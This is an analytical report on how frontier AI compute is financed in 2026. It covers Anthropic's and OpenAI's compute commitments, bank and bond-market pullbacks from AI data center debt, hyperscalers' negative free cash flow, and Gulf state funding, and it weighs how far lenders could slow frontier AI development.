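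By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could have bought the racks in both chip deals for cash instead of leasing them, which would have been impossible when it announced the $50 billion plan.

But Anthropic had also committed to spend far more money than it had. An amendment to its prospectus on November 10 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

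Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast, and over the year to mid-2026 it rose faster than the cost of computing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, however, the cost grew faster than revenue, rising from 48% of it in the second quarter to 58%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the payments for computing are also largely fixed, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Money from shareholders suits this risk because Anthropic can spend it on rent without having to repay it.

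Once shareholders have paid, they can pressure Anthropic mainly through the price of its next share sale. At half the offer price, Anthropic would have to sell about 10% of the company, instead of 5%, to raise another $81 billion. That prospect might make Anthropic more careful, but it wouldn't stop a cluster that is already financed.

The new shareholders can't expect to outvote management either. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special Class F share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities. Google and Amazon bought preferred shares in 2026 for about $10 billion and $5 billion respectively, but those shares have no voting rights. They have also agreed to limit their ownership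 to 14.99% and 12%, though each can waive its own limit.

Google and Amazon have one power that ordinary shareholders lack, because they have promised further money in conditional installments. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more from Google through December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and conditions under certain computing agreements. That amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

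These conditions reward speed, because Anthropic could miss the targets and lose access to the money if it held back a model or slowed its expansion over a safety concern. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that capital can put a price on risk but "more often prices the speed", and these two contracts fit that description. However, Anthropic could now do without the money. Even the full $35 billion is about a sixth of the combined total of what it had on hand in October and the proceeds of the share sale.

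### What Anthropic still depends on

Anthropic calls its own clusters Anthropic Direct. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), its partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Rent under the five-year equipment leases totals $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic itself buys very little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start.

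Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with the three largest cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Zinner describes how Anthropic can exit these contracts and its contracts with SpaceXAI.

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
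| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; it can also cancel capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The cloud companies sell Anthropic computing, own shares in it and compete with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Anthropic can move some work between suppliers because it has built software that runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier becomes difficult, this helps only if another has spare capacity.

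SpaceXAI may be the most pressing risk. Anthropic's payments to it should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. SpaceXAI can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, and it too is a competitor. In the third quarter, short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. SpaceX received about $5 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Short-term capacity costs much more per unit, so it makes up a smaller share of the machines than of the bill. Still, losing it in three months would hurt Anthropic far more than a lender's refusal to join its next deal.

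Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with its own leased clusters as they open, but some of those clusters depend on other companies' lenders. Anthropic had listed roughly $895 billion of commitments by early November, of which about $214 billion either carried termination rights or depended on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its contract with Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a building lease. A lender that has never dealt with Anthropic could therefore delay Anthropic's growth by refusing to finance one of its suppliers.

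On the clusters that have opened, leasing gives Anthropic some protection. As long as Anthropic pays its rent and keeps to the lease, AI XPV's lenders cannot cut off the racks just because they dislike a model. But Anthropic does not control the whole site, because Fluidstack provides operating services and the project companies own the buildings and their power equipment. If they shut Anthropic out, they would probably be breaking contracts, and they would lose the rent that repays their debts. A government that wanted to stop a training run could still order them to shut Anthropic out.

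Anthropic now has enough cash to do without Broadcom's guarantee for its next cluster, at least if the deal is about the size of the first. It would still need the chips, and Google and Broadcom control the supply of the kind it leases. If either refused to sell, Anthropic would have to turn to Nvidia, AMD or Amazon and compete with every other developer for their chips.

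## Oracle's loans for OpenAI and the credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Anthropic's suppliers guaranteed its debts because they wanted to sell it chips. OpenAI instead relied on Oracle, which promised to rent whole data centers for OpenAI's use. Banks lent tens of billions of dollars to the developers of those data centers because they trusted Oracle to pay the rent. By the autumn of 2026, many lenders wanted to lend less, first to Oracle's projects and then to AI projects in general. Lenders rarely pull back together, so the squeeze is the closest thing so far to a test of how a broad refusal to lend would affect frontier clusters.

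### A chain of promises

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched the Stargate project in January 2025, aiming to build $500 billion of data centers across the United States. At the sites Oracle leases, each party relies on a payment from the next.

| Party | What it provides | Who has to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Construction loans | The developer's project company |
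| Developer | Land, buildings and some equity | Oracle, through rent |
| Oracle | The lease, the chips and the running of the site | OpenAI, through fees for computing |
| OpenAI | AI models | Its customers and, for now, its investors |

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, follows this pattern. Its developer belongs to Blue Owl, the investment firm whose funds own most of Hyperion. Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) puts Blue Owl's equity at about $3 billion. Peck's *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (2026) reports that about 20 banks lent another $18 billion in 2025, helped by Oracle's commitment to lease the site. Debt makes up about 86% of the combined total of about $21 billion. Oracle has to cover the cost of the debt, and a source told Reuters that the company cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances.

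Banks made other loans on the same pattern, including $7.1 billion for the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, and $38 billion for two more Oracle projects. 董 cites The Information for these figures in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*.

The banks mainly have to assess Oracle's credit, which leaves Oracle to assess OpenAI's. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over roughly five years, or $60 billion a year on average. OpenAI does not yet earn that much. In an internal presentation from July 2026, it forecast revenue of $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Over those five years, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in. Investors have to supply the difference, so if they stopped buying OpenAI's shares, OpenAI would soon have trouble paying Oracle.

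Oracle has a mismatch like CoreWeave's. Its quarterly report for November 2025 listed $248 billion of leases that had yet to start, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would need other customers for the decade or more remaining on the leases.

These leases also discourage Oracle from cutting OpenAI off, because Oracle would lose its largest contract and still owe the rent. Loans discourage CoreWeave from restraining its customers in much the same way.

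### SoftBank, SB Energy and Nvidia

SoftBank contributes mainly equity. It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and committed another $30 billion to a funding round in February 2026. It borrows heavily itself, and its ability to keep investing depends partly on bond buyers who may never deal with OpenAI.

SoftBank also has a company that builds sites, SB Energy, which started as a developer of power plants and has moved into data centers. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI chose it to build a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI leases that site directly rather than through Oracle. This brings OpenAI closer to running its own cluster, but it also means that lenders must trust OpenAI's own promise to pay or find another guarantor. SB Energy has filed publicly to sell shares, but 董 reported that the timing was still unclear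 at the end of September.

Nvidia's support for OpenAI turned out smaller than the first announcement suggested. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the cost. Nvidia would have paid in stages, with repeated chances to stop.

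The letter was not binding, and the companies never signed a contract for the full amount. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that Nvidia would probably not invest $100 billion. Amazon and SoftBank promised the rest of that round's $110 billion, so OpenAI was not short of money, at least on paper.

### From Michigan to New Mexico

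Oracle's projects were already under strain in December 2025, when the press reported that Blue Owl would not fund a roughly $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle was to lease for OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell on the news. The data center still seems to have been funded. Schmedders reports that Pimco put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center in April 2026, probably the Michigan one.

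In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's needs changed. Work on the original site continued. Later that month Crusoe, the site's developer, announced that it would build 900 MW of new capacity in Abilene for Microsoft.

JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG led the $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Banks had hoped to pass much of the debt on to other investors, but by mid-October they had been trying without success for more than six months, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026). SnipVote publishes machine-written news summaries, so the length of the delay is uncertain, but better sources describe the same problem with the New Mexico loan.

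In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. One more cut would lower its debt to junk. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk debt they hold, and some are barred from holding any, so Oracle would lose buyers for its bonds. Developers who borrow against Oracle's promise to pay rent would also have weaker backing for their loans.

By September banks were offering the $18 billion New Mexico loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and still could not find enough buyers. 高 reports that they had to keep more of Oracle's debt than planned. At those prices, the loan was worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. If it had four years left, a buyer at 90 cents would earn about three percentage points a year more than the original lenders agreed to. 蕃新聞's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026) attributes the weak demand to construction delays, Oracle's growing debt and doubts about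 the site's power supply.

Then, in late September, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim that events outside its control excuse it from performing a contract on time. Oracle cited possible delays in getting power to the site, although its contract makes Oracle responsible for securing that power.

Oracle was trying to postpone payments, not to leave the project. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during construction and expects about 11% once the campus is finished. Reuters explains that the notice extends the cheaper period and delays the higher rent without shortening the time Oracle must pay it. Two percentage points on $3 billion is about $60 million a year, small next to the cost of the campus. Oracle said the project was still on schedule for 2028.

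Investors reacted to the notice's implications for Oracle. Peck reports that the company's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. If such a bond pays about 6% a year, buyers at that price want a return of about 8%. Part of that increase reflects higher yields on US government debt rather than fear of default. But the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose on the day of the news and reached a record by late October.

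The lenders' contract seems to have protected them well. According to 董, people familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe its rent even if the site never received power. One banker still expected some banks to ask for stronger protection on future loans.

Other investors began checking deals for escape clauses. One hedge fund refused a data center deal because one party could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late, as 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reports. A lawyer described similar deals in which the customer could withdraw after a 180-day delay.

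New Mexico's residents and officials affected the project more directly than its bankers did. Residents had opposed the campus since at least 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans, which forced delays. The banks had already committed their money, but the project still needed state permission.

### Why a bank that cannot resell stops lending

A bank that arranges a very large loan usually plans to keep only part of it. It collects a fee and sells the rest to other banks, insurers and investment funds, which frees it to make more loans. Banks limit how much they will lend to one company or industry, and regulators require them to fund part of every loan with shareholders' money, so an unsold loan leaves a bank with less room under its limits and less of that money for new loans.

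Leaving aside the part that the bank keeps for good, its capacity for new loans is roughly:

new lending per month = lending limit ÷ months needed to resell a loan

Suppose a bank limits itself to holding $6 billion of AI data center loans at any time. If it can resell each loan in two months, it can make $3 billion of new loans a month. If reselling takes five months, it can make only $1.2 billion a month. If buyers disappear, it makes $6 billion of loans and then stops, even if it thinks they are all sound.

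The five months are realistic, since the head of technology lending at a large European bank told reporters that selling debt or transferring its risk could take that long. He or she also said the bank was close to its limit. Banks can also free up capacity by paying an insurer to take on some of the risk. But some of those insurers had said months earlier that they were at or near their own limits for data centers, according to a survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson cited by 金融界.

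Banks tend to hold the debt, wait for better prices and turn new borrowers away rather than cut the price until somebody buys, because the loss on a sale can be much larger than the fee they earned. The New Mexico loan had about 20 lenders, with an average share of $900 million. Selling a whole share at 90 cents on the dollar would lose $90 million. If the bank had earned a 2% fee, or $18 million, the loss would be five times the fee.

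In early November, an unnamed seller offered $500 million of data center debt from about a dozen loans, including one tied to the New Mexico site, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026).

Developers that have already signed loans are mostly safe from this kind of squeeze. The New Mexico developer did not have to return any money when the price of its loan fell to 90 cents on the dollar. The squeeze instead hurts the next developer that seeks a loan from those banks, even if that developer has no connection to Oracle.

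Guarantees don't remove the limit either, because most of the weaker borrowers rely on the same few chipmakers and hyperscalers to back their credit. Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities, a trading firm, warned that the main difficulty might become finding investors willing to take on more risk that depends on those companies, rather than finding a strong guarantor. A lender that already holds a lot of Broadcom-backed debt may refuse a new Broadcom-backed deal for that reason alone.

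### How much the market shrank

Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to about $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 高, *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. That drop overstates the squeeze, because June was the highest month of the year and September was only the second-lowest. Borrowers raised $466 billion over the first nine months, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

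September's mix of borrowing was odd for a credit squeeze. Nervous lenders normally favor strong borrowers, but about $14 billion of the month's total came through high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, the markets for riskier companies. SoftBank alone sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds in Britain, but no AI company sold investment-grade bonds in the United States. The hyperscalers had borrowed heavily before the summer ended and could wait, so much of the drop in borrowing was probably their own choice.

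Morgan Stanley called September a pause, which it attributed to the earlier rush of borrowing, higher interest rates, and the trouble new data centers were having with permits, power and politics. Later figures mostly support that description. An estimate in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) is $133 billion higher than Morgan Stanley's nine-month total. If both count the same kinds of debt, borrowers raised at least $44 billion a month after September, about twice September's figure. The comparison is uncertain because EconoTimes does not say who made the estimate.

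Prices are clearer evidence that lenders had become more cautious. In September investors were wary of bonds from AI companies but bid eagerly for those of banks and manufacturers, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). All four high-yield data center bonds issued between July and the end of September sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten.

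CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. It paid 7.875% interest and agreed to repay the principal gradually, so it would have less to refinance later. According to 董, having Meta as the tenant would once have satisfied investors, but they now wanted to be paid for the risk that the data center would be finished late.

Volta, a neocloud, had to offer more than 11% on a $5 billion loan. By late October, at least 18 data center financings in the markets for risky debt were yielding 10% or more.

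Higher rates hurt building owners most. The best-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% by October. That change adds about 18% to the yearly payment on a loan repaid over 20 years. Long leases often fix the rent, so the owner can't pass the increase on to the tenant.

QTS, a data center operator backed by Blackstone, was one of the few borrowers that reportedly gave up part of a financing. In November it cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone's QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). Some investors thought the interest was too low, while others had limited room to buy more because they already held QTS debt.

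Blackstone could probably have raised the whole sum for QTS by offering a higher interest rate. It preferred not to, because investors might then have demanded higher rates from other Blackstone companies. QTS had wanted the money to replace an existing bank loan, which can stay in place, so it did not lose a building because of the $500 million shortfall.

The strongest report of outright refusal was Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (November 9, 2026). It described banks that had been eager to lend a few weeks earlier and were now reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from leading technology companies. Two sources said the change had come within days, after a sharp fall in technology shares and midterm elections that raised the prospect of closer oversight of data centers. Some lenders were no longer satisfied with guarantees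 from companies including Anthropic, which had needed a guarantor itself five months earlier.

The report does not name a bank or a deal, and lenders' reluctance on a bad day may not last. The one case it names is the neocloud Nebius, which dropped a plan to sell high-yield bonds but took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup in the same month. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said the mood had changed because lenders' books had filled up and they were deciding whether they had done enough for the year. If he is right, some of them will have room again in January.

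To draw in more lenders, Nvidia planned to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other investment firms, and offered to cover part of any fall in the equipment's value. By mid-November the plan had not produced a loan, and some partners wanted Nvidia to promise more, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-generated market note that cites Bloomberg.

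### What worried the central banks

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) warned about AI debt in November. The Bank of England expected AI-related bond issuance by hyperscalers to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts that total at about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies.

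Bonds are only a small part of what the hyperscalers may have to pay. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England estimated their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting leases, guarantees and other contracts. The Bank also warned that joint ventures and special purpose vehicles can hide who would bear a loss.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". For example, Nvidia buys OpenAI's shares, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. Some of Nvidia's sales then depend on its own money, and a lender looking at those sales can't easily tell how much customers would have spent without it.

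Lenders to several projects may also be exposed to the same risk in each of them. Schmedders draws this lesson from the ECB's warning and adds that it matters even if nobody defaults. If one large customer merely cut its spending plans, investors could mark down several investments at once and become less willing to finance new projects, which would hurt careful developers as much as reckless ones.

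These warnings are about losses to investors. The ECB mentions that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous, but it treats them as an operational risk for companies and governments, separate from the debt. Bank supervisors could go beyond warnings and make banks hold more capital against AI loans, and the banks would then lend less to the whole industry, including through guarantors. Such a rule would come much closer to a general refusal to lend than anything lenders did on their own in 2026.

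### Who still got money

| Borrower | What it faced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave up a financing, or part of one** | | |
| Oracle and OpenAI, Abilene expansion | Long talks over financing, changing needs | Dropped the plan; Crusoe found another customer |
| QTS | Investors wanted more interest | Raised $300 million of $800 million and kept its old loan |
| Nebius | Weak market for neocloud bonds | Dropped a bond sale; borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup |
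| CoreWeave | Bond yields above 16% | Ruled out unsecured debt for now; used customers' advances |
| Nscale, Firmus Grid and Elice | Weak demand from investors | Setbacks to share offerings |
| **Paid more** | | |
| CleanSpark | Discount and gradual repayment | Raised $2.3 billion |
| Volta | Yield above 11% | Offered investors a $5 billion loan |
| Anthropic, Project North Star | Higher rates, stronger guarantee | Raised $63 billion |
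| SpaceX | Rates up to 8.75% | Raised $44 billion |
| **Raised money without reported difficulty** | | |
| SoftBank | – | Raised about $10 billion in high-yield bonds |
| Amazon | – | Raised £4.25 billion |

The two largest deals in the table were for frontier developers, Anthropic and SpaceX, which together raised $107 billion for chips, more than 200 times the sum that QTS did not raise. Neither found it easy, but each closed its largest chip financing to date. The squeeze mostly hurt companies with weak credit and no strong backer. If it had lasted, it would probably have left fewer, richer companies developing frontier AI without slowing the leaders much.

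None of the reports behind the table identifies a frontier site where construction stopped because lenders refused to fund it. At the end of September, market participants told The Information that no borrower had been forced to withdraw a major deal so far. The New Mexico campus may open late because of its power supply and local opposition. Some projects may have been canceled without publicity. The investment firm Carlyle passed on several recent deals, and KKR was avoiding remote data centers because they would be hard to reuse once a lease ended. 金融界 does not say whether other lenders took their place.

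It is also too early to see the full effect. A large site takes one to several years to build, so a loan that banks refused in October 2026 would have paid for capacity in 2028 or later. The squeeze could still slow growth then, even though clusters already under construction kept their funding.

This is an imperfect test of deliberate restraint because the lenders were worried about credit risk, delays in power and construction, local opposition and how much AI debt they already held. Better terms can offset these concerns. Anthropic's banks stayed when Broadcom improved its guarantee, and SpaceX's lenders accepted a higher rate. A lender who thought a model might cause a catastrophe would have less reason to accept either, so a refusal on that ground could last longer. But it would need to be at least as widespread as the 2026 pullback, when the lenders who withdrew shared a strong motive,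 the fear of losing their own money.

No lender is reported to have refused a loan because of danger from the models. The closest case is Anthropic's share sale, which the company postponed from October to November. People familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by 高, that one reason was a call by leaders of the largest AI companies to slow the technology down. Anthropic chose to postpone the sale without investors having refused to buy, and the Associated Press reported that it went ahead on November 19.

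By early December, strong companies could still borrow, though at higher rates than in the spring. The AI industry's suppliers had lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, before AI shares rallied at the end of the month. But the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had just set another record. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. If the shortfall is even half that size, many borrowers will ask lenders for more time, and lenders will have more influence over them than they had in 2026.

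## Paying without outside lenders: large technology companies, Gulf state funds and Chinese groups

The lenders who pulled back in the autumn of 2026 could hurt only the builders that needed their money. The largest technology companies can pay for most of their clusters from their own earnings. Gulf governments can draw on oil wealth, and Chinese groups raise most of their money at home. All of them still need chips and electricity, which they can't always buy even when they have the money.

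### Hyperscalers begin to outspend their cash

Hyperscalers long paid for data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests in buildings and equipment. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023 their combined operating cash flow had grown by about 23% a year and their capital spending by about 70% a year. If both trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, would turn negative.

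Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. This was the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. The companies were still about $17 billion ahead after the first half, so the whole shortfall came from the third quarter.

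Ehsan gives the third-quarter figures for Alphabet and Microsoft. The other quarterly figures come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) and, for Amazon, Wallstreetcn and 第一财经. Most of the spending plans are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Oracle's quarter ran from June to August.

| Company | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Full-year spending plan |
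|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $42.4 billion | –$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $42.3 billion | –$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $32.8 billion | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | $58.0 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | $23.1 billion | –$5.4 billion | $90–95 billion |
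| All five | $230.1 billion | $198.6 billion | –$31.5 billion | – |

Alphabet and Meta both reached this point earlier than Epoch AI had expected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was partly temporary, since it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine that quarter and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells. Microsoft still has cash to spare, but it expects to spend over $50 billion in the next quarter, which would use up most of the margin.

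S&P expects free cash flow at six companies (these five and SpaceX) to stay negative through 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 第一财经.

### What the companies do for money

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described the change as it was starting. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that the same five companies had historically carried less debt than other American firms. They expected the companies to borrow much more, and thought selling shares would be slow and expensive because it would dilute existing shareholders and AI valuations were volatile.

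Alphabet has since sold shares anyway, raising $85 billion by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In the third quarter it raised $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, more than four times its shortfall. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first in dollars since 2017. The five companies also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months.

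The BIS economists also found that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. They estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average loan was $169 million, so most of this money went to companies much smaller than a hyperscaler.

AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate and other borrowers paid 6.1, so lenders saw AI as an ordinary risk. Shareholders, however, were paying prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. By October, lenders had moved some way toward the view that they had underestimated the risk.

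Shareholders have also shown displeasure, with little effect. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after its results, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, but it kept its spending plan. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares also fell 7%. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 to raise money from investors without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

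### How much Amazon could build from cash alone

Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of operating cash flow for the 12 months to September. It can't spend all of that on data centers, because it also buys robots, warehouses and satellites. In the third quarter its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts as capital spending, or 65%. If the division got the same share of a year's cash, and a gigawatt costs $40 billion, Amazon could afford:

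$168.3 billion × 0.65 ÷ $40 billion per GW = 2.7 GW a year

The range is 2.2 to 3.6 GW if the cost per gigawatt is off by 25% either way. This is slightly too high, since part of the cloud division's money goes to ordinary servers and to replacing old ones. Even so, Amazon could probably build the equivalent of one Colossus 2 every year, and perhaps two, without borrowing or selling shares, if it cut its 2026 spending plan by about a quarter. The smaller plan would still be well above the $128 billion it spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

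If the five companies had not borrowed, sold new shares or drawn on their savings in the third quarter, they would have had to cut capital spending as a group by 14%, or by about 19% if they had kept paying dividends. Four of the five had raised their spending by 84% in a year, so even the larger cut would have left them spending far more than a year earlier.

A lasting refusal to lend would matter more, because the companies could then increase spending only as fast as their cash flow grew. On Epoch AI's trend, that would reduce spending growth from 70% a year to 23%. But the companies would choose what to cut, and one that cared most about its leading models could protect its largest cluster and delay other projects.

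Hyperscalers also rent many buildings from companies that borrow to build them, as Meta will at Hyperion, so they would lose capacity if lenders refused to lend to those companies. Alphabet has less freedom to cut back than one would expect from its cash flow, because it has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned spending for 2026.

Oracle, with its weak credit rating, needs outside money most, but customers now provide some of it. According to Wallstreetcn's account of Oracle's earnings call, the company said in September that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would need no further capital from it, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

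Oracle also gave lenders price evidence that CoreWeave had not. Customers renewed or took over every chip contract that expired in the quarter at prices 20% higher, and most of those chips were at least four years old. The increase came during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what old chips would fetch in a slump.

Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter, counting finance leases, instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late, not because it lacked money.

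### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It is to include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. If the government wants the cluster, it can fund it without bank loans.

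Progress has nevertheless been slow. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) said the first phase would start before the end of the year. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 MW, or 4% of the campus, as expected in 2026.

Press reports value the campus at $30 billion, which can't be the full price. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost about $200 billion, and the buildings and power equipment alone would cost $60 billion or more. The $30 billion may refer to the 1 GW cluster or to a first stage.

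Several parties outside Abu Dhabi can delay or stop the project. The US government has the clearest veto, because G42 needs its permission to import advanced American chips. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Those would draw about 70 MW, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Filling even the first 200 MW would therefore require further licenses, or chips that American companies import under their own licenses.

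Iran has shown that it can disrupt the plan too. After it named the campus as a target, the UAE began revising the design, which was originally a single site of ten square miles. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the replacement as a network of smaller, fortified sites. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites six people familiar with the change. Separate sites will probably cost more, and training one model across them would be harder.

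Electricity could become another constraint. Zanon (2026) calculates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

### How far Gulf money goes

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that Humain was going ahead with plans for more than 6 GW. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $240 billion, about a quarter of the fund's assets under management at the end of 2024. Much of the fund's wealth is already tied up in other projects, so it can't pay the full amount outright.

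Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers from other investors, Saudi and foreign, enough for about 60 MW. If Western investors refused, the fund could easily cover that sum itself, but it would have much more trouble replacing them across all 6 GW.

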